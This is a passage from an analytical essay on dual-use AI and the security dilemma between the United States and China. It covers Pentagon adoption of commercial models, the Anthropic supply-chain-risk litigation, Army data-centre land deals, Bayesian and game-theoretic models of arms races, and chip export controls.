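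Cole McFaul, who worked with Bresnick on the 2025 study, was more impressed. CSET quotes him as being surprised by the "sheer ambition" of the military's plans and the wide range of technologies in the data. Both views could be right, because an award notice shows that the military ordered something but not that it works or that soldiers use it.

This is a problem for both China and its rivals. When fusion works badly, civilian AI adds less to military power than the policy intends. But foreign governments can read the policy much more easily than measure its results, so cautious ones may assume it works. China then faces the suspicion that fusion causes without getting the full military benefit.

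### Commercial models in the American armed forces

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War), issued a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". It aimed to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth also told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from forbidding particular military uses.

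If the department meets its 30-day goal, foreign observers will be able to test a new commercial model and get a fair idea of what American units will be using a month later, apart from any special tuning. But each new commercial release will then also be a military development, however its makers describe it.

American units already use such models widely. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has commercial frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. Users of Maven, a battlefield intelligence system from the software company Palantir, have worked with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. This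 is spin-on by Kot's measure. Kot also notes that American AI companies once rejected defence work but have increasingly embraced it.

The United States also falls short of its strategy in practice. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the models to other programs. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a military can have the same model as a company and get much less out of it.

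The US government has less control over companies than the Chinese government does. American companies have no party cells and can sue officials. But the dichotomy that worried Kot is not clear-cut in the United States either. The government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others.

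### Data centres on Army bases

The US Army is also inviting companies to build commercial data centres on its land. *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) reports that the Army asked for proposals on 19 November 2026. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the nine sites, which include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and several depots. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and companies have until 18 January 2027 to apply. The Army prefers proposals that combine a power plant with a commercial data centre. It will consider a power plant alone, but not a data centre alone.

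Electricity is central to the offer. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The power plant next to a data centre would therefore be the base's emergency supply, giving the project a military function even if the data centre never processed military data.

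In two earlier projects, the Army would give private developers land in exchange for computing power. *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power"), an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes both projects, drawing on the *Financial Times*. At the end of March 2026, the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The developers would pay the full cost, about $2 billion per project, and get the land without charge. In the longer term, the Army wants sites that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and their own energy supply.

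At these sites, a data centre inside the fence of a base may belong only partly to the military, or not at all, although an analyst would usually conclude from its location that it is military.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These prohibitions conflicted with Hegseth's order that contracts allow any lawful use.

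Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". News accounts of the meeting added that Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over possible risks such as spying or sabotage. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Anthropic told the court the government typically reserves the label for companies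 from countries it sees as adversaries. Hegseth formalised the decision on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, and on 6 March gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government in late August. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but forbids it to turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

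The two courts understood the government's motives differently. Lin wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them, according to Fortune (2026). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The fear has some basis because an AI developer can change how the next version of a model behaves, whereas a gunmaker has no say over a rifle after the sale.

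On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably agree to hear it because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

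Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

### What a foreign observer could learn from the dispute

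Anthropic's technology had military uses even though the company defied the Pentagon. A Chinese analyst who heard about the dispute might wrongly conclude that the technology was civilian. Claude was already being used on classified systems. Anthropic objected to only two military and security uses and permitted everything else an army does with a language model. One of the two prohibitions also protected only Americans, so it offered foreigners no reassurance.

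The refusal also did little to limit what the American military could do, because other companies offered similar models on the Pentagon's terms. But replacing a commercial model across classified systems took more than six months, even with a firm order from top leadership, though Michael said the Maven work had moved months earlier. The delay fits Hickey's view that connecting a model to military systems is one of the slower parts of conversion.

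An outsider can learn more from the dispute about the state's hold over firms. Anthropic refused, stayed in business, sued the government and won in one of two courts. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the PLA. But the American government showed that it could make refusal expensive. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and every other AI company could see this.

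The more companies use their freedom to refuse military work, the more that freedom should reassure a rival state. Suppose that 90 out of 100 developers would work for the army willingly and that the government could force a fifth of the others. The army could then call on 92 developers, nearly as many as the 100 it would have if the government could force everyone. If only 30 were willing, the army could call on 44 instead of 100, and the freedom to refuse would matter a great deal. The United States in 2026 looks more like the first case. Refusals also matter less because an army needs only one or two good suppliers.

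The quarrel did make American military AI easier to see, because court filings revealed dates, contract terms and uses. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records that the news outlet The Intercept had sued to obtain. Foreign governments can read all of this, but they mostly learn that the leading American AI companies work for the military. This openness therefore reduces their uncertainty without making them feel safer.

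Kot's indicators, applied to both countries, give the following picture.

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" force | Military-civil fusion, with a central commission |
| Spin-on | Leading commercial models on classified and unclassified systems | Many private suppliers, though established defence firms lead |
| Spin-off | Little among leading AI developers, which began outside the defence industry | A legacy of an economy once organised around defence |
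| Steering of the economy | Mostly markets, with some state shareholdings | Planning, industrial policy and state capital |
| Control of companies | Founders and shareholders | Often people close to the state; party cells in many firms |
| Legal duties | Priority for defence orders | Support for intelligence work |
| Power to intervene | Considerable, but companies can fight it in court | Considerable, with few independent checks |

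The United States integrates its civilian and military sectors at least as closely as China does, and its armed forces may well make more use of leading commercial AI models. But the Chinese state has more control over its firms. American analysts therefore worry that it could force Chinese companies to do military work, while Chinese analysts can worry about the military work that American companies have already agreed to do.

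### Comparing the money

Commercial spending on AI is far larger than the military spending that outsiders can identify. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) forecast $175 to $185 billion, and Meta forecast $115 to $135 billion. Together these forecasts come to $490 to $520 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, less than 3 per cent of that total. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other vehicles, so the amount for AI itself was smaller.

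The Chinese figures are older and less certain. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. The Chinese government publishes no figure for military AI, but Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy estimated in 2021 that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. On these numbers, Alibaba's planned annual investment is about eleven times the PLA's estimated annual spending on AI.

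Military budgets, however, do not list secret programmes separately, and they often include AI software in the cost of an aircraft or a general computing contract. They also omit most of the research and training costs of the commercial models that armies pay to use, because the developers' investors and other customers have already covered them. A small military budget can therefore buy a very capable system.

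The Army's land deals would be even harder to find in a budget. The deals at Fort Bliss and Dugway together involve about $4 billion of private investment, equal to 30 per cent of the Pentagon's request for autonomy. Since the Army would exchange land for computing power, that computing power might never appear as AI spending. The $4 billion would count as commercial investment, even though part of what it bought would serve the military.

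## What an ambiguous buildup tells a rival

Chinese analysts who read about the Army's land deals have to judge whether the United States now looks more likely to use force for gain, and how much more harm that force could do. A new data centre may reveal almost nothing about a country's intentions but still give a rival good reason to worry about the computing power inside it.

### Updating a belief about intentions

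Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. An observer starts with an estimate, asks how often each kind of state would act as this one has, and moves the estimate towards the kind that would do so more often. If both kinds would do it equally often, the estimate stays put. With E for "the other state is expansionist", S for "it is security-seeking" and B for "it builds", the rule is

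P(E | B) = P(B | E) × P(E) / [P(B | E) × P(E) + P(B | S) × P(S)]

P(E) is the rival's belief that the state is expansionist before seeing the buildup, and P(E | B) is that belief afterward. P(B | E) is the chance that an expansionist state would build, and P(B | S) is the chance that a security-seeking state would.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is expansionist, and it watches for an easily recognised offensive weapon, such as a fleet of landing ships. It expects 90 per cent of expansionist states to build one, and 30 per cent of security-seeking states, because some of them are frightened enough to want an offensive weapon. Out of 1,000 possible rivals, 300 are expansionist, and 270 of those build the fleet. The other 700 seek only security, and 210 of those build it. So 270 of the 480 builders are expansionist,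 and if the rival builds a fleet, the government should raise its estimate from 30 to 56 per cent. If the rival does not build a fleet, the estimate should fall to 6 per cent, because only 30 of the 520 states without one are expansionist.

Commercial AI is different because nearly every state wants it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are expansionist and the rest are security-seeking, and that 95 per cent of the expansionist states and 90 per cent of the security-seeking ones would build large data centres. Then 285 of the 915 builders, or 31 per cent, would be expansionist.

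| | Offensive weapon | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expansionist states that build | 90% | 95% |
| Security-seeking states that build | 30% | 90% |
| Belief before | 30% | 30% |
| Belief after seeing it built | 56% | 31% |
| Belief after seeing restraint | 6% | 18% |
| Chance of seeing restraint | 52% | 8.5% |

Restraint in AI would lower the estimate to 18 per cent, but the government would see such restraint in fewer than one case in eleven.

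The strength of each piece of evidence is the ratio of the two building rates, which is 3 for the landing ships and about 1.06 for the data centres. Moving the estimate as far as the fleet does would take about twenty independent observations as weak as the AI buildup. Twenty data centres would not be independent observations, because the same customers and commercial race explain all of them.

### Trusted and distrusted builders

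An AI buildup therefore leaves a rival's opinion of the builder roughly where it was, and whether that helps the builder depends on what the rival already thought. If others think a state is 10 per cent likely to be expansionist, building landing ships would raise that figure to 25 per cent, but building data centres would raise it only to 10.5 per cent. The state can so expand its AI industry without losing much trust, even if it really is expansionist.

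A state that starts at 70 per cent is worse off. With landing ships, it could improve its reputation by holding back, which would lower the figure to 25 per cent. With AI, building leaves the figure at 71 per cent. Giving up AI altogether would lower it only to 54 per cent, and the state would lose the industry. Because AI investment is ambiguous, such a state has no good way to reassure its rival, even if it wants only security.

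These results assume that expansionist and security-seeking states are about equally likely to build. That may be roughly true of building data centres, but less true of building far more than any customer would pay for. If 60 per cent of expansionist states and 30 per cent of security-seeking ones would go that far, a rival that saw a state do so would raise its estimate that the state was expansionist from 30 per cent to 46. Jervis gives two cases in which governments reasoned from amounts in this way. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said that the difference would make an American attack possible, so insisting on it suggested that the United States wanted to keep that option. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that German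 rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

Chamberlain could compare German forces with those of Germany's neighbours, but nobody has a similar benchmark for how much computing power a peaceful economy needs. Companies build capacity for demand that may never arrive, and an analyst cannot easily tell a bad investment from a military reserve.

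### Expected threat

Intentions are only half of what a rival has to assess. A simple way to combine the two halves is to multiply them:

expected threat = belief that the state is expansionist × military capability it could use

Suppose the compute a state could convert to military use is worth 10 units of capability, and a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state's aims are hostile. The expected threat is 3. The state then triples its convertible compute, all of it in commercial data centres. Capability rises to 30 and the rival's estimate rises to 31 per cent. The expected threat roughly triples, to about 9.3, and almost none of the increase comes from the change in the rival's estimate.

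| Belief before the buildup | Expected threat before | Expected threat after tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 21.3 |

The threat rises by about the same proportion for all three states, but by more than 14 units for the distrusted state and about 2 for the trusted one. Even after tripling its compute, the trusted state poses less of a threat than the distrusted one did before its buildup.

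The calculation covers only the capability that comes from compute. If a state has 8 units of capability from ships, missiles and soldiers and 2 from AI, tripling the AI brings the total from 10 to 14, and the expected threat rises by about 45 per cent. Extra compute may also be worth less to an army that cannot yet connect its models to its command systems. A recognisable weapon that tripled capability would raise both terms, taking the threat from 3 to nearly 17, so an ambiguous buildup is much less alarming than an open one of the same military value.

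A rival would struggle to measure the capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that assessments of what it can do are often far off, and that parties are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead even if they agreed about each other's motives.

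### When states choose what to reveal

In the example, the building rates were fixed. Real governments know that others are watching, and may build or hold back partly for the impression it makes. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, worked out what rational observers should then conclude. Each state in the model is either greedy or security-seeking, and each gathers private intelligence that leaves it either trusting or fearful of the other. Each is therefore unsure of the other's aims and of what the other thinks of its own. Each then decides whether to build and whether to attack, and attacking first brings an advantage.

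In one outcome of the model, only the trusting security-seeker refrains from building. An observer who sees a buildup can therefore infer that the state is either greedy or afraid, and should become more fearful even without prejudice or panic. Kydd thereby fills the gap that *The Security Dilemma Revisited* found in Jervis's account of how rational states could spiral.

Commercial AI weakens this mechanism, because even a state that wants only security and trusts its rival has a commercial reason to build. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to hold back to show good intentions. Holding back on an ordinary arms programme at least saves money. A state that gave up data centres to reassure a rival would lose the income they are expected to earn as well as military potential, so very few states would do it, whatever their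 aims.

Kydd also explains that small gestures do not work because an aggressive state would be just as willing to make a concession with no military value. A persuasive concession has to carry a moderate risk, since giving up too much would leave the state that made it vulnerable. With AI, that balance is difficult to find because neither side knows how much military value a given amount of computing has.

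Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic about reassurance in general. A state that wants to prove its motives usually has to make itself more vulnerable to the aggressor it fears. Montgomery argues that it doesn't help if defence is strong and clearly different from attack, although Jervis's theory suggests that reassurance should be easiest under those conditions. When defence is strong, every state buys it, including those with aggressive plans, so buying it proves little and only large concessions will reveal benign motives. For example, if 90 per cent of security-seeking states and 80 per cent of expansionist ones buy defences, then by Bayes' rule, a rival that sees a state buy them should lower its estimate that the state is expansionist only from 30 per cent to 28.

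Montgomery concludes that a state can safely reveal its motives only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. He draws on the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies. A large commercial data centre does not meet the first condition, because outsiders cannot tell whether it would support attack or defence. Montgomery's argument implies that a state that limited its AI industry to reassure others would risk its own security and might not reassure them much.

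*Hedging for Better Bets* offers a partial solution. In its model, limited containment by a declining state, short of war, reduces what a rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, so the rising state's cooperation becomes better evidence of its intentions. In the earlier example, this policy would lower the share of expansionist states that hold back. However, the model does not assume uncertainty about the rising state's commercial growth itself, and the rising state may find it hard to see containment as limited if it slows ordinary business.

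Promises become even harder to believe when a powerful future AI system is at stake. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They accept that such a lead may prove impossible and that other countries may fear it anyway. In their model, a state makes a promise and incurs a penalty if it later breaks it. The rival then decides whether to attack before the lead arrives. An aggressive state would always rather make the promise than be attacked, so it makes the same promise as a restrained state, and the rival cannot tell which kind of state it faces. The promise can still keep the peace if the penalty is at least as large as everything an aggressive state would gain by breaking it, but few penalties are large enough to offset the gains from such a lead.

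Patell and Guest add that leaders who are restrained today might not stay restrained once nobody could stop them. But they argue that uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival has to believe that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use it to destroy others. If each of these seemed 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent, and a modest promise might be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

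Glaser argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) that the kinds of state in the example can overlap, because a state can be greedy and insecure at once. A government needs to deter such a rival, but doing so with offensive forces may add to the fear that makes it dangerous. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard answer to a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure one calls for more care because of the security dilemma. An AI buildup that barely changes beliefs about a rival does little to help a government choose between these policies.

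### Hidden arming and uncertain races

A rival that learns nothing about a state's motives may still fear that the state will convert its civilian computing power to military use before anyone notices. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled a state that can invest in a large and rapid increase in its military power. If the other side can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing and peace holds. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to reveal the new capability only once it is in place. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of arming, so it could attack a peaceful state that has no such programme.

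*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which has always insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would have said the same if the programme were meant to change the balance of power, so its statement doesn't help a rival judge the programme's purpose. An owner's assurance that a data centre serves only businesses is uninformative for the same reason.

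Other models show why a state might prefer to stay ambiguous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises several. In one by Kydd, states that others consider weak tend to arm in private to get better terms in later bargaining. Meirowitz and Sartori found that states prefer to keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely. Bas and Coe studied a strong state that receives unreliable reports about a weaker one's weapons programme. The strong state's estimate of how soon the programme would finish predicted preventive war better than the programme's existence did. If this holds for AI, a rival should care less about whether a data centre could serve an army than about how quickly it could do so.

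Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, shows how the fear of a sudden conversion can drive up arms levels even when nobody is uncertain about anybody's aims. Two states take turns of equal length, and in each turn both choose whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. The states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still, so they stop at the first level *a* where

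*a* + 1 < *m* × *a*

The two rivals stop building at one unit each if an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage, at three units each if it needs 1.5 to 1, and at eleven units each if it needs only 1.1 to 1.

The 1 in this formula is the amount a state can add before its rival reacts. Suppose civilian data centres let a state add three units unnoticed. With *m* at 1.5, the condition becomes *a* + 3 < 1.5 × *a*, and each state has to reach seven units instead of three. Convertible compute works like a hidden reserve, so each side needs a larger standing force to guard against it. Fearon's model, however, assumes that each state wants to conquer the other if it can do so easily. Two states that sought only security, and knew this about each other, would have no reason to arm against such a reserve.

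It is unclear whether more information would calm a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled two states competing to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, and the winner may accidentally cause a disaster that harms both. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety to win.

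Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the model's formula for the chance of winning, a lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 per cent chance when decisiveness is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when it is 10. Public information is safer than private information in the model except when decisiveness is high. Openness could therefore do harm in a rivalry where both sides believe that a slight lead in AI will decide the outcome.

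In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model rivals that would like to stop, but only if the other stops too. Their subject is companies, though they note that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. When each side sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither develops the technology beyond a definite limit. If they are slow to notice, a side that stops may wait too long for the other to follow, and racing forever can become a stable outcome. Ambiguous data centres would make a halt slower to detect, because a country that stopped its military AI work would look much the same as before.

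Trust also affects the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. At low trust, every outcome ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the two sides may stop immediately or race to disaster. At high trust, two rational rivals are very unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate range, slightly faster detection can make the outcome worse, although further gains in speed improve it, because each side is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

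These models simplify greatly, and most assume that the players know more than governments do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing to superintelligence and agreeing to a moratorium, leaves each side's uncertainty about who is ahead for future work. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) show how much harm a little uncertainty can do. In their model, two states each get a slightly inaccurate private reading of the offence–defence balance. If attack has the advantage, each state does best to arm whatever the other does, but if defence has it, both do best when neither arms.

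A state whose reading clearly favours attack will arm. A state whose reading favours defence slightly more thinks there is about an even chance that the other's reading favours defence less than its own and that the other will arm. It arms too if it will hold back only when the other is more likely than not to do the same. The same reasoning then applies to a state whose reading favours defence slightly more still, and so on, until every state arms, however strongly its reading favours defence. Both may be certain that they are safe with each other, and certain that the other is certain, but at some further level of beliefs about each other's beliefs, they are no longer certain.

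The condition about better-than-even odds follows from the fear of exploitation that Jervis described, and the unravelling happens only where that fear is strong enough. In many of the cases Acharya and Ramsay examined, letting the two sides talk first made no difference. Because experts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence, each government has to guess what its rival's experts have concluded.

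### Planning for the worst

Some governments would prepare as if the rival were certainly expansionist, rather than 30 per cent likely to be, because wrongly trusting it could be fatal. The expected threat from the tripled compute then rises from 9.3 to 30. New evidence about the rival's intentions, including signs of restraint, would not change this assessment, because the government already treats expansionism as certain. A government can also overestimate capability. If the rival's army can use only 5 per cent of the chips and the government counts all of them, it overestimates the capability by a factor of 20. Together the two assumptions inflate the threat more than sixtyfold.

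In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues, however, that assuming the worst can support overly provocative policies that make the state adopting them less safe.

A state can arm out of caution without misjudging the probabilities, though, and the same ambiguous evidence can justify restraint by a state that needs less assurance. Suppose a state believes there is a 31 per cent chance that its rival is not security-seeking. If every security-seeking state held back from military AI, the chance of the rival's restraint would be 69 per cent. That is enough for a state that needs only even odds to hold back itself, but well short of enough for one that needs 90 per cent because being caught unarmed would be a catastrophe.

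Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure of an aggressor. American officials later had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A government's reaction to a foreign AI buildup likewise depends on how long it thinks it could safely be behind.

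The fear of falling behind can also persist after the facts no longer justify it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that American uncertainty about German progress helped drive the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

### Assuming that peaceful aims are obvious

The failure of empathy that Jervis described leads a government to underestimate how often security-seeking states build. In the landing-ship example, a government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious might expect only 5 per cent of such states to build the ships, instead of 30 per cent. Seeing a rival build them would then raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is aggressive from 30 to 89 per cent, when the correct figure is 56.

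Commercial AI gives some protection against this error, since a rival has business reasons to build even if it feels safe. But a government might still decide that a rival with nothing to fear would build more slowly or leave the work to the market. If it lowered its estimate of the share of security-seeking states that would build as much from 90 to 60 per cent, the same data centres would move its belief that the rival wants more than security to 40 per cent instead of 31, and the evidence would look less ambiguous than it is. The rival may also not see a commercial industry as harmless. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

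Jervis adds that leaders who don't understand the security dilemma think arms cost only money. They overlook the reaction their arms will provoke, so they see no harm in buying more when in doubt. He thought such attitudes could change. By the mid-1970s, 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

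A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows both habits applied to a technology with civilian uses. It compared British and Russian plans for railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum said that building alone would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, or Russia a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would lose only the money it had spent. On that reasoning, Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would.

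## US chip export controls and China's response

A government alarmed by another country's AI buildup can expand its own, and it can also stop selling chips to that country if the country depends on them. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced controls on exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. One semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the United States wanted to weaken China's military capacity and was not trying to separate the two economies. Kot quotes both and asks how a government that wanted only security could end up taking a step that others saw as economic war.

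### How restrictions could feed a spiral

One explanation for the escalation is that American officials cannot tell which Chinese buyers will pass advanced chips, or the models trained on them, to the army, so they restrict all buyers. Chinese companies with no military customers lose chips they need, and Chinese leaders infer that the United States wants to hold their country back. They respond by subsidising a domestic chip industry and withholding materials that American factories need. American officials see this as a hostile state tightening its control of a strategic industry, so they add new restrictions.

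A hypothetical example shows why the United States and China could see the same export rule differently. Suppose 100 Chinese companies buy advanced chips, and five of them supply the army. American investigators identify four of the five and wrongly suspect ten of the other 95. If the United States blocks only the suspects, 14 companies lose their chips and one military supplier keeps buying them. A ban on all 100 stops that supplier too, but it also cuts off 85 more civilian companies. An American official who thinks one missed supplier could be disastrous may still choose the ban. Chinese officials would see that 95 of the 100 companies harmed had nothing to do with the army.

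Kot reviews several versions of this process that scholars have described. Lim and Ferguson (2019) called it a "technology security dilemma", in which each state takes measures that it considers legitimate but the other sees as a threat to its own security. Kania and Segal (2021) described a "techno-security dilemma", in which one country's drive to innovate provokes a similar drive in the other. They put more weight in their account on promoting technology than on restricting it. James Johnson argues in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that the difficulty of telling civilian from military AI makes such a dilemma worse.

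A missile is obviously dangerous, but according to Lupovici (2021), someone first has to persuade a government that a commercial chip is. Politicians who describe a civilian technology as a threat may win support at home for restricting it. They may also lead the other state to describe their country's technology as a threat, which leaves both states less secure. If Lupovici is right, ambiguity cannot start a spiral unless people choose to present the technology as a military danger.

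The process also differs from an ordinary arms race, in which each state responds to the other's weapons by building its own. The United States and China buy from each other, so each can respond by cutting off something the other needs. Kot notes that scholars disagree on whether export controls are defensive, because they protect a country's own technology, or offensive, because they damage the other's industry. Diplomats once had the same difficulty deciding whether tanks were offensive or defensive.

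### From military buyers to the whole country

The United States long tried to treat civilian and military buyers in China differently. After the Chinese army's attack on protesters in June 1989, it stopped selling China arms but continued to sell dual-use goods. Under rules introduced in 1996, American companies could sell a Chinese civilian buyer a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. In 2007 the Commerce Department restated its general policy of approving exports for civilian use and refusing those that would contribute directly and significantly to Chinese military power. It also began to exempt trusted civilian buyers in China from some licence requirements.

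These rules left most trade unrestricted. Kot cites an estimate that the United States exported $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China in 2020, and that 97.9 per cent of it needed no licence.

The Commerce Department used the Entity List for buyers it distrusted. Exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to the foreign parties on it. The department started the list in 1997 to stop sales that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and widened it in 2007 to cover other threats to American security, including support for China's military modernisation. Kot sorted the Chinese entries by the reason the department gave for listing them.

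| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |
| Total | 182 | 1,059 |

Military end use accounts for 580 of the 877 additions, or about two thirds. Kot thinks this shows that American officials saw more and more Chinese companies as tied to the army. But the military share of the list barely changed while the whole list grew almost sixfold. It was 73 per cent in 2019 and 67 per cent in 2025, or 77 per cent in 2025 without the entries about Russia, which mostly followed the invasion of Ukraine. A general worsening of relations could produce that pattern as easily as a new difficulty in telling civilian companies from military ones. Kot also found the phrase "military-civil fusion" in the published justifications for only 175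 Chinese companies.

The US government had mixed motives for adding the telecoms company Huawei to the list in May 2019. Members of Congress had worried about Huawei's links to the Chinese state since at least 2012, but the Commerce Department mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran. According to Kot, the government also wanted to pressure China in trade talks.

Court cases are better evidence than a long list of how hard it is to identify military companies, because officials have to believe they can identify a company before they list it. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it considers part of China's military industry, and several of them have sued. It removed Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, before the courts had given a final ruling, but immediately relisted Hesai, citing newer information. Some analysts cited by Kot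 suspected that the Pentagon gave way to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court. If so, a foreign company's removal from the list is poor evidence that it is civilian, and the public cannot check whether the original listing was right.

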